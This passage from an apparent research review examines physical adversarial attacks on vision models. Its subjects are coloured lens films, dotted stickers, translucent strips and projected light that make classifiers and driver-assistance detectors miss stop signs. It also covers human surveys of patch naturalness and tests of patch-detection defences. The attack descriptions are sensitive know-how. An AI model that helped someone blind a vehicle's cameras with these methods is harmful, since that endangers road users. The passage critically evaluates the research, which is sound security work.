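| Outdoors | 91 of 105 | 86.67 | 79–93 |
| Stop sign, 0° | 23 of 27 | 85.19 | 66–96 |
| Stop sign, 30° | 21 of 27 | 77.78 | 58–91 |
| Stop sign, 45° | 23 of 27 | 85.19 | 66–96 |

The ranges overlap so much that the trials don't establish any difference between indoors and outdoors or between angles. The dip at 30° is a difference of two photographs. The ranges are calculated as if every photograph were a separate test, although many showed the same object. The outdoor trial covered three kinds of object, so it is weak evidence about the rest of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

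Hu and Shi don't state how opaque the printed films were. In their digital test, the attack's success rate reached 87% only at an opacity between 0.6 and 0.7, where an ordinary blend removes most of the picture's contrast. If the printed films behaved like the simulated ones, they were probably about that opaque, and anyone looking at the photographs would have noticed them.

The phone's colour correction may also have weakened the tint, since it tries to remove the kind of overall cast that a film produces. Hu and Shi write that the choice of camera doesn't affect the attack, but they give no figures for other cameras. In the six-camera trial of printed patches, the choice of camera made a large difference.

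### Transfer from photographs that had already worked

Hu and Shi then gave stop-sign photographs to seven other classifiers. The attack's success rate ranged from 80% to 100% and was 100% in 15 of the 21 combinations of classifier and angle.

These percentages come from very few photographs. At 0° the rates are 80%, 93.33% and 100%, which fit 12, 14 and 15 successes out of 15. The rates at 30° fit a total of 13 photographs, and those at 45° fit 15. Even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of 78%.

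All of these photographs had already fooled ResNet50. That inflates the rates, because a photograph that defeats one classifier is more likely to defeat another, but the effect is limited. At 0°, the film fooled ResNet50 in 85% of the photographs, and Inception-v3 failed on 80% of the selected ones. If the 15 selected photographs were typical of ResNet50's errors, the film fooled both classifiers in about 68% of all the photographs (0.85 × 0.80). Inception-v3's overall failure rate would then be between 68% and 83%, depending on how it did on the photographs that ResNet50 got right. It is unclear why only 15 of the 23 successful photographs at this angle were used in the transfer test.

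The comparison with the digital transfer test is more puzzling, because attacks usually weaken when moved from a digital file to a real camera. Hu and Shi selected the images in the same way for both tests. In the digital test, the films fooled Inception-v3 and GoogLeNet less than 30% of the time, but printed films fooled Inception-v3 80% to 92% of the time and GoogLeNet 100% of the time.

The printed films may have been stronger than the simulated ones, or the classifiers may have had trouble with the stop sign even without a film. ImageNet's label for a stop sign is "street sign", and Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, found that ResNet50 correctly labelled only 64% of ImageNet's test photographs of street signs before any attack.

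### What a clear film would show

A clear film of the same plastic would show how often the classifier fails because of glare, blur or a difficult scene. A randomly coloured film with the same opacity as the optimised one would show how often any tint is enough to make the classifier fail.

Suppose a classifier failed on 30 of 100 photographs through a clear film, 70 through films of random colour and 85 through optimised films. The plastic and the scene would account for 30 failures, tinting in general for another 40, and the search for the right colour for the last 15. If the random films also caused 85 failures, an attacker could skip the search and buy any coloured sheet. Hu and Shi's results are compatible with either case, but their digital tests, in which plain magenta produced most of the effect at an opacity of 0.4, suggest that the search adds fairly little.

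### Dots on the lens

Li and colleagues had already attacked a camera in 2019 by placing a transparent sticker with six small printed dots on its lens. A dot on the lens is far out of focus, so even an opaque one appears in the picture as a translucent blur. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot makes the blur fainter without making it smaller. The attacker therefore can't draw fine patterns and can choose little beyond the dots' positions and colours.

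To make the simulation realistic, the researchers photographed a scene with and without each of 50 single dots and fitted the simulated blur to the photographs. For each dot on the sticker, the program tried all 20,250 combinations of ten printable colours and the points on a 45 × 45 grid, and kept the one that worked best. Finally, it adjusted the positions by following the gradient of ResNet50's output, which makes this a white-box attack.

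Each sticker had to make the classifier give one chosen wrong label to every object of one class. The researchers filmed each object from many angles and classified 1,000 frames per video.

| Object | Intended wrong label | Intended label given (%) | Correct label given (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyboard | Mouse | 54.8 | 27.1 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2 | 32.0 |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 60.5 | 19.4 |
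| Street sign | Envelope | 52.5 | 22.2 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7 | 33.0 |

On average, the classifier gave the intended label in 52.5% of frames and the correct one in 26.7%. The trial included no video without a sticker, so some of the errors may have had other causes. But a classifier is unlikely to label a street sign a guitar pick by accident, and in the digital test ResNet50 gave that label to none of the untouched street signs. The sticker trial is therefore more convincing than the film trial, where any error counted. "Space bar" is the least convincing of the five target labels, because every keyboard has a space bar.

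Later papers, including Hu and Shi's, list the sticker's outdoor success rate as 73.26%. This is 100% minus the 26.74% of frames that were labelled correctly, so it counts every kind of error. Three of the five videos also showed a keyboard or a coffee mug, which are not typical outdoor objects. The figure is therefore a poor benchmark for the film's 86.67%.

Keeping the sticker inconspicuous made the attack weaker. In the digital test, the share of keyboards misclassified as mice rose from 27.9% with one dot to 49.6% with ten, but Li and colleagues printed only six so that the pattern would remain hard to see. When they let the program choose any size, opacity and colour, the classifier labelled 83% of street signs "projector", but the resulting pattern was too opaque to go unnoticed and needed colours that the printer couldn't produce.

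### A pattern that hides only stop signs

In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) attacked detectors rather than classifiers, aiming to make a car's camera miss stop signs while still detecting other road users and objects. They optimised eight blurry ovals against YOLOv5, with a loss that rewards low confidence in stop signs and penalises any change in confidence for other objects.

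They printed the ovals on a transparent sheet about 15 × 8 mm and put it on the lens of a webcam, which filmed driving videos on a computer screen. They also tested ovals with random positions and colours, and two sheets of plain colour. The table gives the share of objects that the detector missed, out of those it had found through the bare lens.

| Sheet on the lens | Stop signs missed (%) | Other objects missed (%) |
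| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised ovals | 42.27 | 21.54 |
| Random ovals | 20.57 | 19.27 |
| Plain red | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| Plain cyan | 98.9 | 81.6 |

The optimised pattern worked as intended, hiding about 22 percentage points more of the stop signs than random ovals did, but only about two points more of everything else.

The plain sheets are the closest thing to the control missing from the film trials, and they hid far more than the optimised pattern without any search. The search made the attack more selective. Zolfi and colleagues compare the effect of the plain sheets to blocking the lens. These results come from a detector, and the camera was filming a screen. A filter may affect a screen's narrow bands of red, green and blue light more strongly than it affects daylight. Even so, the results make it doubtful that an attacker needs an optimised colour just to make a tinted camera fail.

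Zolfi and colleagues also used plain colours in a demonstration on a real car. With a red sheet over the front camera of a Tesla Model X, the driver-assistance system failed to detect a stop sign. With a cyan sheet, it displayed a red traffic light as green. This is evidence that the attack once worked on a commercial system, but it doesn't measure today's risk, because the paper gives no success rate for the car and Tesla's software has changed since 2020.

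Even with the optimised ovals, the detector eventually found the stop sign in most scenes, but so late that the car had little time to react.

### One strip across the lens

In *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023), Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues replaced the ovals with a single translucent strip, which is easier to position. They chose its position, colour, width and opacity using particle swarm optimisation, a black-box search that adjusts many candidate strips at once, moving each partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best version found by any of them. The equipment cost less than $7, presumably excluding the phone.

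The researchers attacked a YOLOv5 detector trained on Chinese traffic signs. Indoors, they filmed printed signs with a phone. The strip succeeded in 78.16% of 1,630 frames showing two identical signs, and in 96.31% of 4,772 frames showing two different signs. Outdoors, they filmed 2,624 frames of real signs. The text gives a success rate of 83.31% for these frames, but the summary table gives 88.31%. The rates for the 27 combinations of distance and angle average about 84%, so the lower figure is probably right. A 2024 conference version by Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues contains the same mismatch.

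These frame counts exaggerate the amount of evidence. With the camera facing the sign directly, the strip succeeded in 57% of frames at 4 m, 100% at 5 m and 60% at 6 m, and there is no obvious reason for such jumps. Each of the 27 combinations has about 97 frames on average, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the outdoor trial is closer to 27 separate observations than to 2,624.

The success rate also depends heavily on the detector. In digital tests, a strip covering a tenth of the picture's width at an opacity of 0.5 succeeded 98.5% of the time against the traffic-sign detector. Strips of the same width and opacity succeeded only 33.6% and 44.4% of the time against two detectors trained on everyday objects.

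For the physical transfer test, Tiliwalidi and colleagues again used only frames that had fooled the original detector. Three other detectors failed on every outdoor frame in that set. As with the coloured film, the printed attack transferred better than the digital one, which had succeeded 65% to 80% of the time.

### Coloured light on the object

An attacker without access to the camera can project coloured light onto the object being photographed. Hu, Shi and Tian (2022) did this with an ordinary projector in *Adversarial Color Projection*, taking the photographs with an iPhone 6s. ResNet50 mislabelled the object in all 74 indoor photographs and a street sign in 82.14% of 112 outdoor photographs.

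In the digital test, the program could also choose which part of the object to light. Magenta was the most effective colour, with a 98.1% success rate, but even grey reached 77.8%, so most of the success did not depend on a strong colour. In the physical trial, the light covered the whole object because the researchers thought a partial shape would look less natural. They say the attack threatens systems in low light, where sunlight doesn't wash out the projection.

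In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) used sunlight as the light source. A mirror reflects sunlight through a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out, which casts a coloured shape on the target. The light from a sheet differed in colour from the sheet, which the researchers expected to make attacks fail, so they measured the reflected light and searched only among the measured colours. A printed film has a similar problem, since its colour in a photograph may differ from the one the program chose.

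For the physical trial they printed six pictures, lit each with rectangles in eight colours and photographed them from 2 m, taking 48 photographs with sunlight and 48 with a flashlight. The attack succeeded 81.25% of the time with sunlight and 87.5% with the flashlight, and both rates were identical for three classifiers.

Wang and colleagues take the identical rates as a sign that the attack transfers well, but in their digital tests, rectangles optimised on one classifier fooled five others only 43% to 60% of the time. Another possible explanation is that some of the six prints were hard to recognise under any light, or with no added light. They don't report how the classifiers labelled the prints without the coloured shapes. They also attacked a real-looking stop sign, but give only examples, not a success rate.

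The similar results for films, strips and projected light are not fully independent. Chengyin Hu is an author of all three papers, and all three measured transfer on photographs chosen because the attack had already worked on them. The attacks' designers also ran the trials described here. An independent team could resolve much of the doubt by repeating the trials with clear films and unlit objects as controls.

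### Newer attacks through the lens

Some later work targets a car's distance estimates instead of its object recognition. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) adds a concave or convex lens to a car's camera, which makes objects appear nearer or farther away to software that estimates depth from a single image. Such an error could make a car brake too late even if it still detects the object ahead.

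*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses a small scratch on the lens or its cover to cause errors in depth estimates. The scratch creates a streak of light that resembles the flare from a worn or dirty lens. Coloured films cause wrong labels rather than depth errors, so the two kinds of attack can't be ranked by success rate.

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) uses coloured light to attack newer models that combine images with text. The attack shines a coloured triangle, described by nine numbers, into a scene. The paper reports strong results both in software and with real light. In these trials, nobody appears to have tested a plain coloured film on such models, which are now far more widely used than ResNet50.

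### Who would notice

The attacks are visible to different people:

| Attack | Someone beside the object | Someone inspecting the camera | Someone watching the video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured film | Nothing unusual | A coloured sheet | A tint over everything |
| Dots or ovals | Nothing unusual | A sheet with small marks | Faint spots that stay still as the scene moves |
| Single strip | Nothing unusual | A translucent strip | A faint band that stays still |
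| Projected or reflected light | Coloured light on the object | Nothing on the lens | Coloured light on the object |
| Scratch | Nothing unusual | What looks like wear | What looks like lens flare |

Someone watching the camera's picture can spot a tint straight away if they know what colour the road or wall should be, though they may blame a faulty camera. A film may therefore suit a driverless car, where nobody sees the picture, better than a guarded building.

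Dots and strips are fainter. Li and colleagues think people who aren't looking for their sticker would miss the spots or take them for dust, and Tiliwalidi and colleagues describe their strip as almost invisible without close study. Both groups based these judgements on their own viewing of example pictures. The description of the strip also applies to the indoor trial, where it had an opacity of 0.3 and was a tenth as wide as the picture. Outdoors, the researchers used opacities of 0.4 to 0.5 and strips up to three times as wide, so the outdoor success rate comes from a more visible attack.

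Another objection, raised in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, is that an unfamiliar sheet stuck on a lens has no innocent explanation once an inspector finds it, whereas a scratch does. Attacks that use light leave nothing behind to find. Hu, Shi and Tian point out that a projector can be switched on only for the attack, and they argue that people in cities are used to coloured light falling on signs. But the attacker needs a projector or a mirror with a clear line to the target at the right moment, which could attract attention.

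The main practical obstacle for films and stickers is getting access to the lens. Zolfi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get it through the supply chain, before the camera reaches its owner. Anyone with that access could also cover the lens with tape, so a film is better than tape only if the camera still seems to work. But the plain sheets that hid nearly every stop sign also hid more than four-fifths of everything else.

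## Surveys of how natural the patches look

In surveys, people usually find generated patches more natural than noise patches. But in most of these surveys, people studied pictures closely, so the results poorly predict what a passer-by would notice on a shirt or a road sign.

### Votes on GAN patches

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys, each with a different group of 24 people. One group saw three GAN patches mixed with 12 noise patches from two other teams. The other saw six GAN patches mixed with six real images. Participants voted for every picture that looked natural, and a picture's naturalness score was the share of the group that voted for it.

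The main paper gives scores for six of the 27 pictures. The last column is the 95% confidence interval.

| Survey | Picture | Votes out of 24 | Naturalness score (%) | Plausible range (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With noise patches | Noise patch by Thys and colleagues | 2 | 8.3 | 1–27 |
| With noise patches | Noise patch by another team | 12 | 50.0 | 29–71 |
| With noise patches | GAN patch | 16 | 66.7 | 45–84 |
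| With noise patches | GAN patch | 18 | 75.0 | 53–90 |
| With real images | GAN patch | 15 | 62.5 | 41–81 |
| With real images | Photograph of a dog | 24 | 100.0 | 86–100 |

Both GAN patches got clearly more votes than the noise patch by Thys and colleagues. They led the other noise patch by only four and six votes, which could be chance. Everyone voted for the real dog, nine more people than voted for the GAN patch in the same survey. Hu and colleagues accept that a gap in quality remained.

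### Four picks out of 16

For Diff-NAT, Yan and colleagues had 45 people each pick the four most natural patches. The 180 published votes cover 16 patches. If everyone picked at random, a patch would get about 11 votes on average, and usually between 6 and 17.

| Votes out of 45 | Diff-NAT patches | Patches by other methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 1 | 0 |
| 12–17 | 5 | 3 |
| 8–11 | 0 | 2 |
| 0–3 | 0 | 5 |

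Only the winner, the Diff-NAT patch for YOLOv3, is clearly above chance, with 34 votes (75.56%). Two patches, one of them from a rival method, tied for second with 17 votes each (37.78%), which is borderline. The five patches with three votes or fewer are clearly below chance.

Yan and colleagues entered six of their own patches and only one or two from each rival, which gave them more chances to produce the winner. That doesn't explain the whole result, because their other five patches averaged 14.6 votes, compared with 7.3 for the ten rival patches.

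The winner's 75.56% in Yan and colleagues' survey is not directly comparable with the 75.0% for the best GAN patch in Hu and colleagues' survey, because the voting rules differed. Hu and colleagues let participants vote for as many pictures as they liked, or none, while Yan and colleagues made them pick four of 16, even if all of them looked strange. No GAN patch in Yan and colleagues' survey got more than 38% of the possible votes.

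### Whether stronger attacks look less natural

Hu and colleagues also asked ten people to rank five GAN patches whose latent codes had different maximum values. The codes with larger values gave patches that looked less natural and lowered YOLOv4tiny's AP further. Their description suggests that the order of naturalness exactly reversed the order of attack strength, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. This is decent evidence of a trade-off between naturalness and strength within one generator, and it agrees with the DAP team's finding that a tighter limit weakens the attack. However, a ranking can't show whether even the top patch looked natural. Each setting also had only one patch, although attack strength varies a good deal between runs.

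Sya’ban, Rinaldi and Rahardjo of the Bandung Institute of Technology found the same pattern on traffic signs in a small study, *Generating Naturalistic Adversarial Patch Using Generative AI for Robustness Evaluation*. They started from simple hand-drawn sketches, such as a star or an aeroplane, because people often scribble on signs. A GAN then altered each sketch to mislead YOLOv8x. In a survey, 24 people gave the original sketches an average naturalness score of 43.1% and the altered ones 32.6%. The most effective patches ranked as the least natural.

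The attack was weak. The detector's AP, averaged over strict and loose box matching, was 88.5 on clean signs, 86.0 with the original sketches and 81.4 with the altered ones. The optimisation therefore lowered AP by only 4.6 points while making the patches look less natural. Sya’ban and colleagues also report that errors in locating the signs made some patches too large or too small. A larger patch may be more damaging and more conspicuous, so differences in size could explain part of the correlation.

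### Pictures on simulated cars

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* reviewed 48 physical attacks before running its own study. Papers on 20 of them claimed that the attack looked natural or stealthy, but 11 of the 20 reported no experiment to support the claim. The claim became more common, rising from 7 of the 22 attacks before 2020 to 13 of the 26 from 2020 onwards, according to the list by year in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

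For the study, 126 people recruited on a university campus rated 2,688 computer-generated street scenes, each showing a car. The car was plain or carried either a harmless painting or one of five adversarial patterns. Each scene stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the participant looked. The participant then rated the scene's naturalness from 1 to 5. At least ten people rated each scene.

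Plain cars averaged 3.93 for naturalness, and MeshAdv, the highest-rated of the five attacks, averaged 2.77. MeshAdv doesn't imitate a natural picture, but three of the lower-rated attacks do, including UPC, which keeps its pattern close to a chosen image. So making a pattern resemble an ordinary picture doesn't necessarily make it look natural on a car.

One reason is that a natural picture can be in the wrong place. Some participants remarked on the odd way a picture of the cartoon character Pikachu was attached to the car. Replacing Pikachu with a cat raised that attack's naturalness by 6.01%, and replacing the bird in UPC with a cat raised UPC's naturalness by 8.09%. A further survey supported the idea that the connection between the picture and the car matters. Pictures of dogs are common on T-shirts, so this problem is probably smaller for shirts than for cars or stop signs.

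Viewing conditions had a much larger effect than the choice of picture. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* reports that changing only the conditions improved naturalness by up to 34.73%. Ratings were higher in brighter light and at greater distances. UPC looked more natural overall than an attack called AdvCam, but AdvCam could look more natural from 10 m away or from certain angles. A survey that shows each patch once, flat and close up, can therefore misjudge which would look more natural on a street.

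In the eye-tracking data, people gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. This correlation doesn't show whether an odd pattern attracts the eye or people look longer at a car they already find odd. One of the five attacks was designed to avoid human attention, but people's gaze was no different with it than with the others.

### Recoloured images

No survey seems to have shown people photographs taken through a coloured film. The closest evidence is from *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which tested six attacks on whole images, including Hosseini and Poovendran's shift of hue and saturation. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The table also gives the average rating from the vision-language model GPT-4o.

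| Attack | Success against the classifier (%) | People, altered images | People, real photographs | GPT-4o, altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 |
| cAdv (recolours regions) | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 |
| Natural Color Fool (recolours regions) | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion model) | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 |
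| AdvPP (diffusion model) | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| ACA (diffusion model) | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings for real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. The smallest difference was 1.1, for AdvPP, and the difference for the hue shift was almost 2. People could evidently tell that something was wrong with the colours, even though the hue shift's changes were fairly subtle and greyish.

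In the paper's results, the two attacks that succeeded least often got the two best ratings from people for how real their images looked, and the one that succeeded most often got the worst. The rank correlation between success and rating is −0.83, which points to a trade-off, although six attacks are too few to be confident. The paper concludes instead that the two aren't correlated.

The real photographs also got lower ratings when shown alongside more convincing fakes. In the AdvPP experiment, their rating fell from about 1 to 0.59. The same effect may have influenced Hu and colleagues' surveys, since a GAN patch may look more natural among noise patches than among photographs.

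These participants were harder to fool than a typical person watching camera footage. They had passed a colour-blindness test, read an explanation of common edits, and picked out the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. The classifier under attack had also been trained to resist small changes, so the attacks had to make larger ones. But a strong film would probably be easier to spot than the hue shift, because it also removes contrast.

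### Scores computed by software

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers compute naturalness instead. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *MVPatch*, keep a patch close to a chosen picture and score the resemblance from 0 to 100. With a sign error in the printed formula corrected, their published scores for the patches fit

$$\mathrm{NS} = 100\left[0.7\cdot\frac{c_g+c_r}{2} + 0.3\cdot\frac{d_g+d_r}{2}\right]$$

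Here $c_g$ measures the patch's cosine similarity to the picture on a scale from 0, the similarity of a plain grey square, to 1, a perfect match. The term $c_r$ uses random noise as the zero point instead, and $d_g$ and $d_r$ are the corresponding measures for the Euclidean distance between the pixels. One patch has $c_g = 0.73$, $c_r = 0.90$, $d_g = 0.58$ and $d_r = 0.69$, which gives it a score of about 76.

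The score measures resemblance to one picture, so a flawless photograph of something else would probably score low. The formula would give a plain grey square about 27, although the paper's table lists it as 0. Zhou and colleagues report a threshold of about 75 for looking natural, based on feedback from 20 people, but they don't give the question or the answers.

The score is still useful for comparing patches based on the same picture. Tripling the weight on resemblance raised the score from 35.59 to 81.01, but it also weakened the attack, with AP rising from 32.30 to 39.69. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off. The trade-off is mild, since AP was still well below the 65.70 measured with the unaltered picture.

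Standard measures of image quality agree poorly with people's ratings. The best of the 13 existing measures tested on the simulated cars was structural similarity, which the AdvART team used to judge its patches. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A network trained on the human ratings reached 0.75, but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs, so it can't yet replace asking people.

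Fazlija and colleagues found an even worse mismatch between automatic measures and human ratings. Natural Color Fool came first when they combined eight automatic measures into one ranking, although people had rated its images lowest.

GPT-4o came closer to human judgement. It rated each image separately, following instructions based on those for the participants. It rated 89% of the hue-shifted images negatively and 96% of the real photographs positively, but it gave negative ratings to only 29% of the AdvPP images, which people on average found suspicious. Rating every image from one attack would cost at most about $5, compared with about $293 for a human survey, so a model is a cheap way to reject obvious failures. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. These tests didn't include any naturalistic patches.

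### Noticing a patch in passing

People often miss things in plain view when their attention is on something else. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), a study of how people overlook small AI edits to photographs, cites an experiment in which about half the observers failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit while they were counting. It also cites a finding that expert radiologists looked directly at an anomaly without reporting it. A survey that asks people to judge a patch draws their attention to it, so it probably overestimates how many would notice it in the street.

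Studies of driving have come closer to real conditions. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports a study in which 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car with a driver-assistance system and saw highway footage with adversarial patches added. At the two stealthier settings, fewer than 20% would have taken over the driving after seeing still images of the patch, and nobody would have after seeing it on video. A result of zero among 30 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The difference between stills and video suggests that surveys using still pictures overstate how alarming a patch would be on the road.

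*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested patches that look like dirt on a road and mislead lane-keeping software. The researchers told participants only that the survey was about driving decisions on different road surfaces. Participants saw the view from the driver's seat at five moments, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the attack would succeed. At two of these moments, apparently those that leave a driver time to react, about as many people would have taken over the driving for the two stealthier patches as for a harmless patch of plain colour. This design is better than a vote on naturalness because it measures what people would do, avoids leading them to expect an attack, and includes a harmless object for comparison.

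A harmless but slightly odd object makes an even better control. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) surveyed people online about a traffic cone reshaped to fool a car's sensors, an ordinary cone and two broken ones. People accepted the adversarial cone at least as readily as the ordinary one, and found it less suspicious than at least one of the broken cones. For a patch on a shirt, the equivalent control would be an ordinary but badly printed picture.

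Looking realistic is also different from being read correctly, and a single naturalness score would miss the difference. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured the two separately for images that software reads as a stop sign but people should not. For one attack that included the word "STOP", 63% of participants found the image realistic, but 68% recognised it as a stop sign, which defeated its purpose. For another, which incorporated pictures such as pandas, only 21% saw a normal sign.

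A patch can also escape notice by being almost invisible. For *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared attacked images with clean ones side by side. They identified the attacked image 4.2% of the time, versus 94.5% for an older method. But such faint changes would probably not survive printing, so this result has little bearing on naturalistic patches on clothing.

Nobody appears to have tested whether people notice a naturalistic patch on someone walking past. A 40 × 30 cm dog on a T-shirt is easy to see, but its wearer only needs it to seem unremarkable. The driving studies come closer to measuring this than the votes on naturalness do, because they test whether a person would act on what they saw.

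## Tests of defences

Software that checks each image before the detector runs may still detect a patch that passers-by take for an ordinary print, but software trained mostly on noise patches tends to miss naturalistic ones. Defences that learn what ordinary images look like, or that train the detector itself to withstand attacks, work fairly well against both kinds. In some tests, though, a naturalistic patch does slightly more damage than a noise patch when a good defence is running, even though it does much less damage than a noise patch when there is no defence.

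### How NAPGuard finds patches

In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a patch detector with naturalistic patches in mind. They trained YOLOv5, an object detector, to draw boxes around a single class, "patch", instead of its usual classes.

Wu and colleagues assembled a dataset called GAP, which contains 9,266 photographs with 25 different patches, and used 5,617 of the photographs for training and 3,649 for testing. Fifteen of the patches are naturalistic: nine GAN patches by Hu and colleagues, three made with DM-NAP and three from *Legitimate Adversarial Patches*. The other ten are noise patches or garish textures, six of them made with T-SEA.

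Their design assumes that the harmful part of a patch lies in its high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. In a noise patch, this fine detail differs from the surroundings. In a naturalistic patch, they argue, it blends in, so a finder learns the wrong cues. Their remedy is to train the finder on a sharpened copy of each image $x$ as well as the original, so that the whole scene has strong fine detail and the finder has to learn subtler differences. The sharpened copy is

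$$G(x) = x - \nabla^2 x$$

In its common form, the Laplacian $\nabla^2 x$ adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. For a pixel of value 120 with four neighbours of 100, that gives 400 − 480 = −80, so the sharpened value is 120 − (−80) = 200. In a flat area the Laplacian is zero, so sharpening changes nothing.

The training loss has three parts:

$$L = 0.6\,L_d + 0.4\,L_a + 10\,L_p$$

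$L_d$ measures the finder's errors on the original image, and $L_a$ measures its errors on the sharpened one. $L_p$ penalises differences between the network's internal features for the two versions, which encourages the finder to use cues that remain after sharpening.

When NAPGuard runs on a new image, it first lightly blurs some areas to suppress what Wu and colleagues call natural features. To choose these areas, it heavily smooths a copy of the image and marks every place where the copy is more than two standard deviations above its mean. By the printed formula, these are the brightest parts of the picture, which may not contain much natural detail. Sharpening alone brought the average score on naturalistic patches to 90.9, and adding the blur raised it only to 91.0.

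### Scores on the 25 patches

In this test, AP measures how well a finder locates patches, so a higher score is better for the defender. The table averages the scores over five families of noise patch and three of naturalistic patch, weighting each family equally.

| Patch finder | Noise patches | Naturalistic patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LGS (looks for abrupt changes in brightness) | 9.5 | 5.0 |
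| SAC (outlines patches pixel by pixel) | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| Ad-YOLO (finds patches and ordinary objects) | 53.1 | 30.8 |
| Plain YOLOv5 finder | 71.8 | 52.9 |
| NAPGuard | 90.3 | 91.0 |

The plain patch detector was trained on the same photographs as NAPGuard, without the sharpening or the blur. It scored 19 points lower on naturalistic patches than on noise patches, which suggests that a natural look helps a patch evade detection by software. But the patch's family mattered more than whether it looked natural. The detector's scores on the noise families ranged from 99.4 for T-SEA to 42.1 for a patch designed for T-shirts, and it scored 68.0 on the GAN patches.

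Wu and colleagues advertise a 60.24-point improvement on naturalistic patches, which is NAPGuard's lead over Ad-YOLO. NAPGuard leads the plain finder by 38.1 points.

SAC, a defence from 2022, scored 0 on all three naturalistic families. It also scored 0 on two of the noise families, so the patches' natural look can't fully explain its failure. The test put SAC at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues used it with its original training, whereas NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO and the plain finder were all trained on GAP. They also converted SAC's outlines into boxes and required an IoU of at least 0.5, so an outline covering a third of a patch scored the same as no outline.

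### Fine detail or training data

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the 2025 benchmark of existing attacks, tested 11 defences on 94 patches in 94,000 images. It measured the overlap between the area a defence marks and the true area of the patch, so a defence that marks only part of a patch gets partial credit. Overlap is given here as a percentage. PAD uses a general-purpose segmentation model to look for regions that don't belong with their surroundings. NutNet is trained to reconstruct blocks of ordinary images and flags blocks it reconstructs badly.

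| Patch | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-SEA noise patch | 21.2 | 77.2 | 23.9 | 18.1 |
| 2019 noise patch | 20.9 | 65.2 | 21.4 | 20.8 |
| GAN patch | 0.1 | 10.6 | 25.5 | 38.9 |
| DM-NAP patch | 1.3 | 35.0 | 18.6 | 13.0 |

On this fairer measure, SAC finds parts of noise patches but almost never finds a naturalistic one. NAPGuard also does much worse on naturalistic patches, although in its own tests it scored 88.3 on GAN patches and 98.7 on DM-NAP. A likely reason is that it had learned the particular pictures in GAP, while the benchmark generated new ones. PAD and NutNet show no consistent difference between the two kinds of patch. Neither depends on a collection of known patches, so unfamiliar pictures pose no special problem.

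The benchmark's researchers reject the high-frequency explanation in favour of one based on the distribution of the data. They plotted the frequencies in five kinds of patch and found little difference in fine detail between the naturalistic ones and the others. They then calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses a trained network to estimate how different two sets of images are. The noise patches were closer to one another than to the naturalistic ones. Training a program on one kind of noise patch therefore exposes it to images similar to other noise patches, but may not expose it to anything like an adversarial patch that looks like a dog.

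If this explanation is right, training the finders on more varied patches should help. The researchers retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their new collection and measured how well an object detector then found people. AP rose by an average of 15.09 points over seven attacks. It rose by only about 8 points on the two naturalistic attacks, partly because those patches had done little damage before the retraining. It rose by about 29 points on two kinds of noise patch that the researchers had left out of the retraining, so much of the average gain has nothing to do with naturalness.

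Retraining NAPGuard on varied examples raised its average precision (AP) from 71.4 to 85.7 under the DM-NAP attack and from 79.0 to 85.4 under the GAN attack. It then detected these naturalistic patches about as well as those from the three noise attacks in the retraining set, for which AP ended between 85.1 and 86.3.

Unfamiliar patches are hard to detect even when they aren't designed to look natural. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) used features from a vision transformer to train simple classifiers to judge whether an image contained an adversarial patch, drawing on ten patches from an existing collection. The classifier that did best on new patches was right about 97% of the time when tested on the patch it had trained on, but only 77% to 80% of the time when tested on the other nine. They warn that near-perfect results on familiar patches can give a false sense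 of security.

Training data is the better-supported explanation, but it doesn't account for everything. NAPGuard and the plain finder used the same photographs, yet sharpening raised the score on naturalistic patches from 52.9 to 90.9. The high-frequency account could explain this gain, but so could training data, since a sharpened copy is an extra training example that looks different from the original. Adding copies altered in some other way, such as by colour or contrast, would show whether the gain came from fine detail.

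### Damage left after the defence

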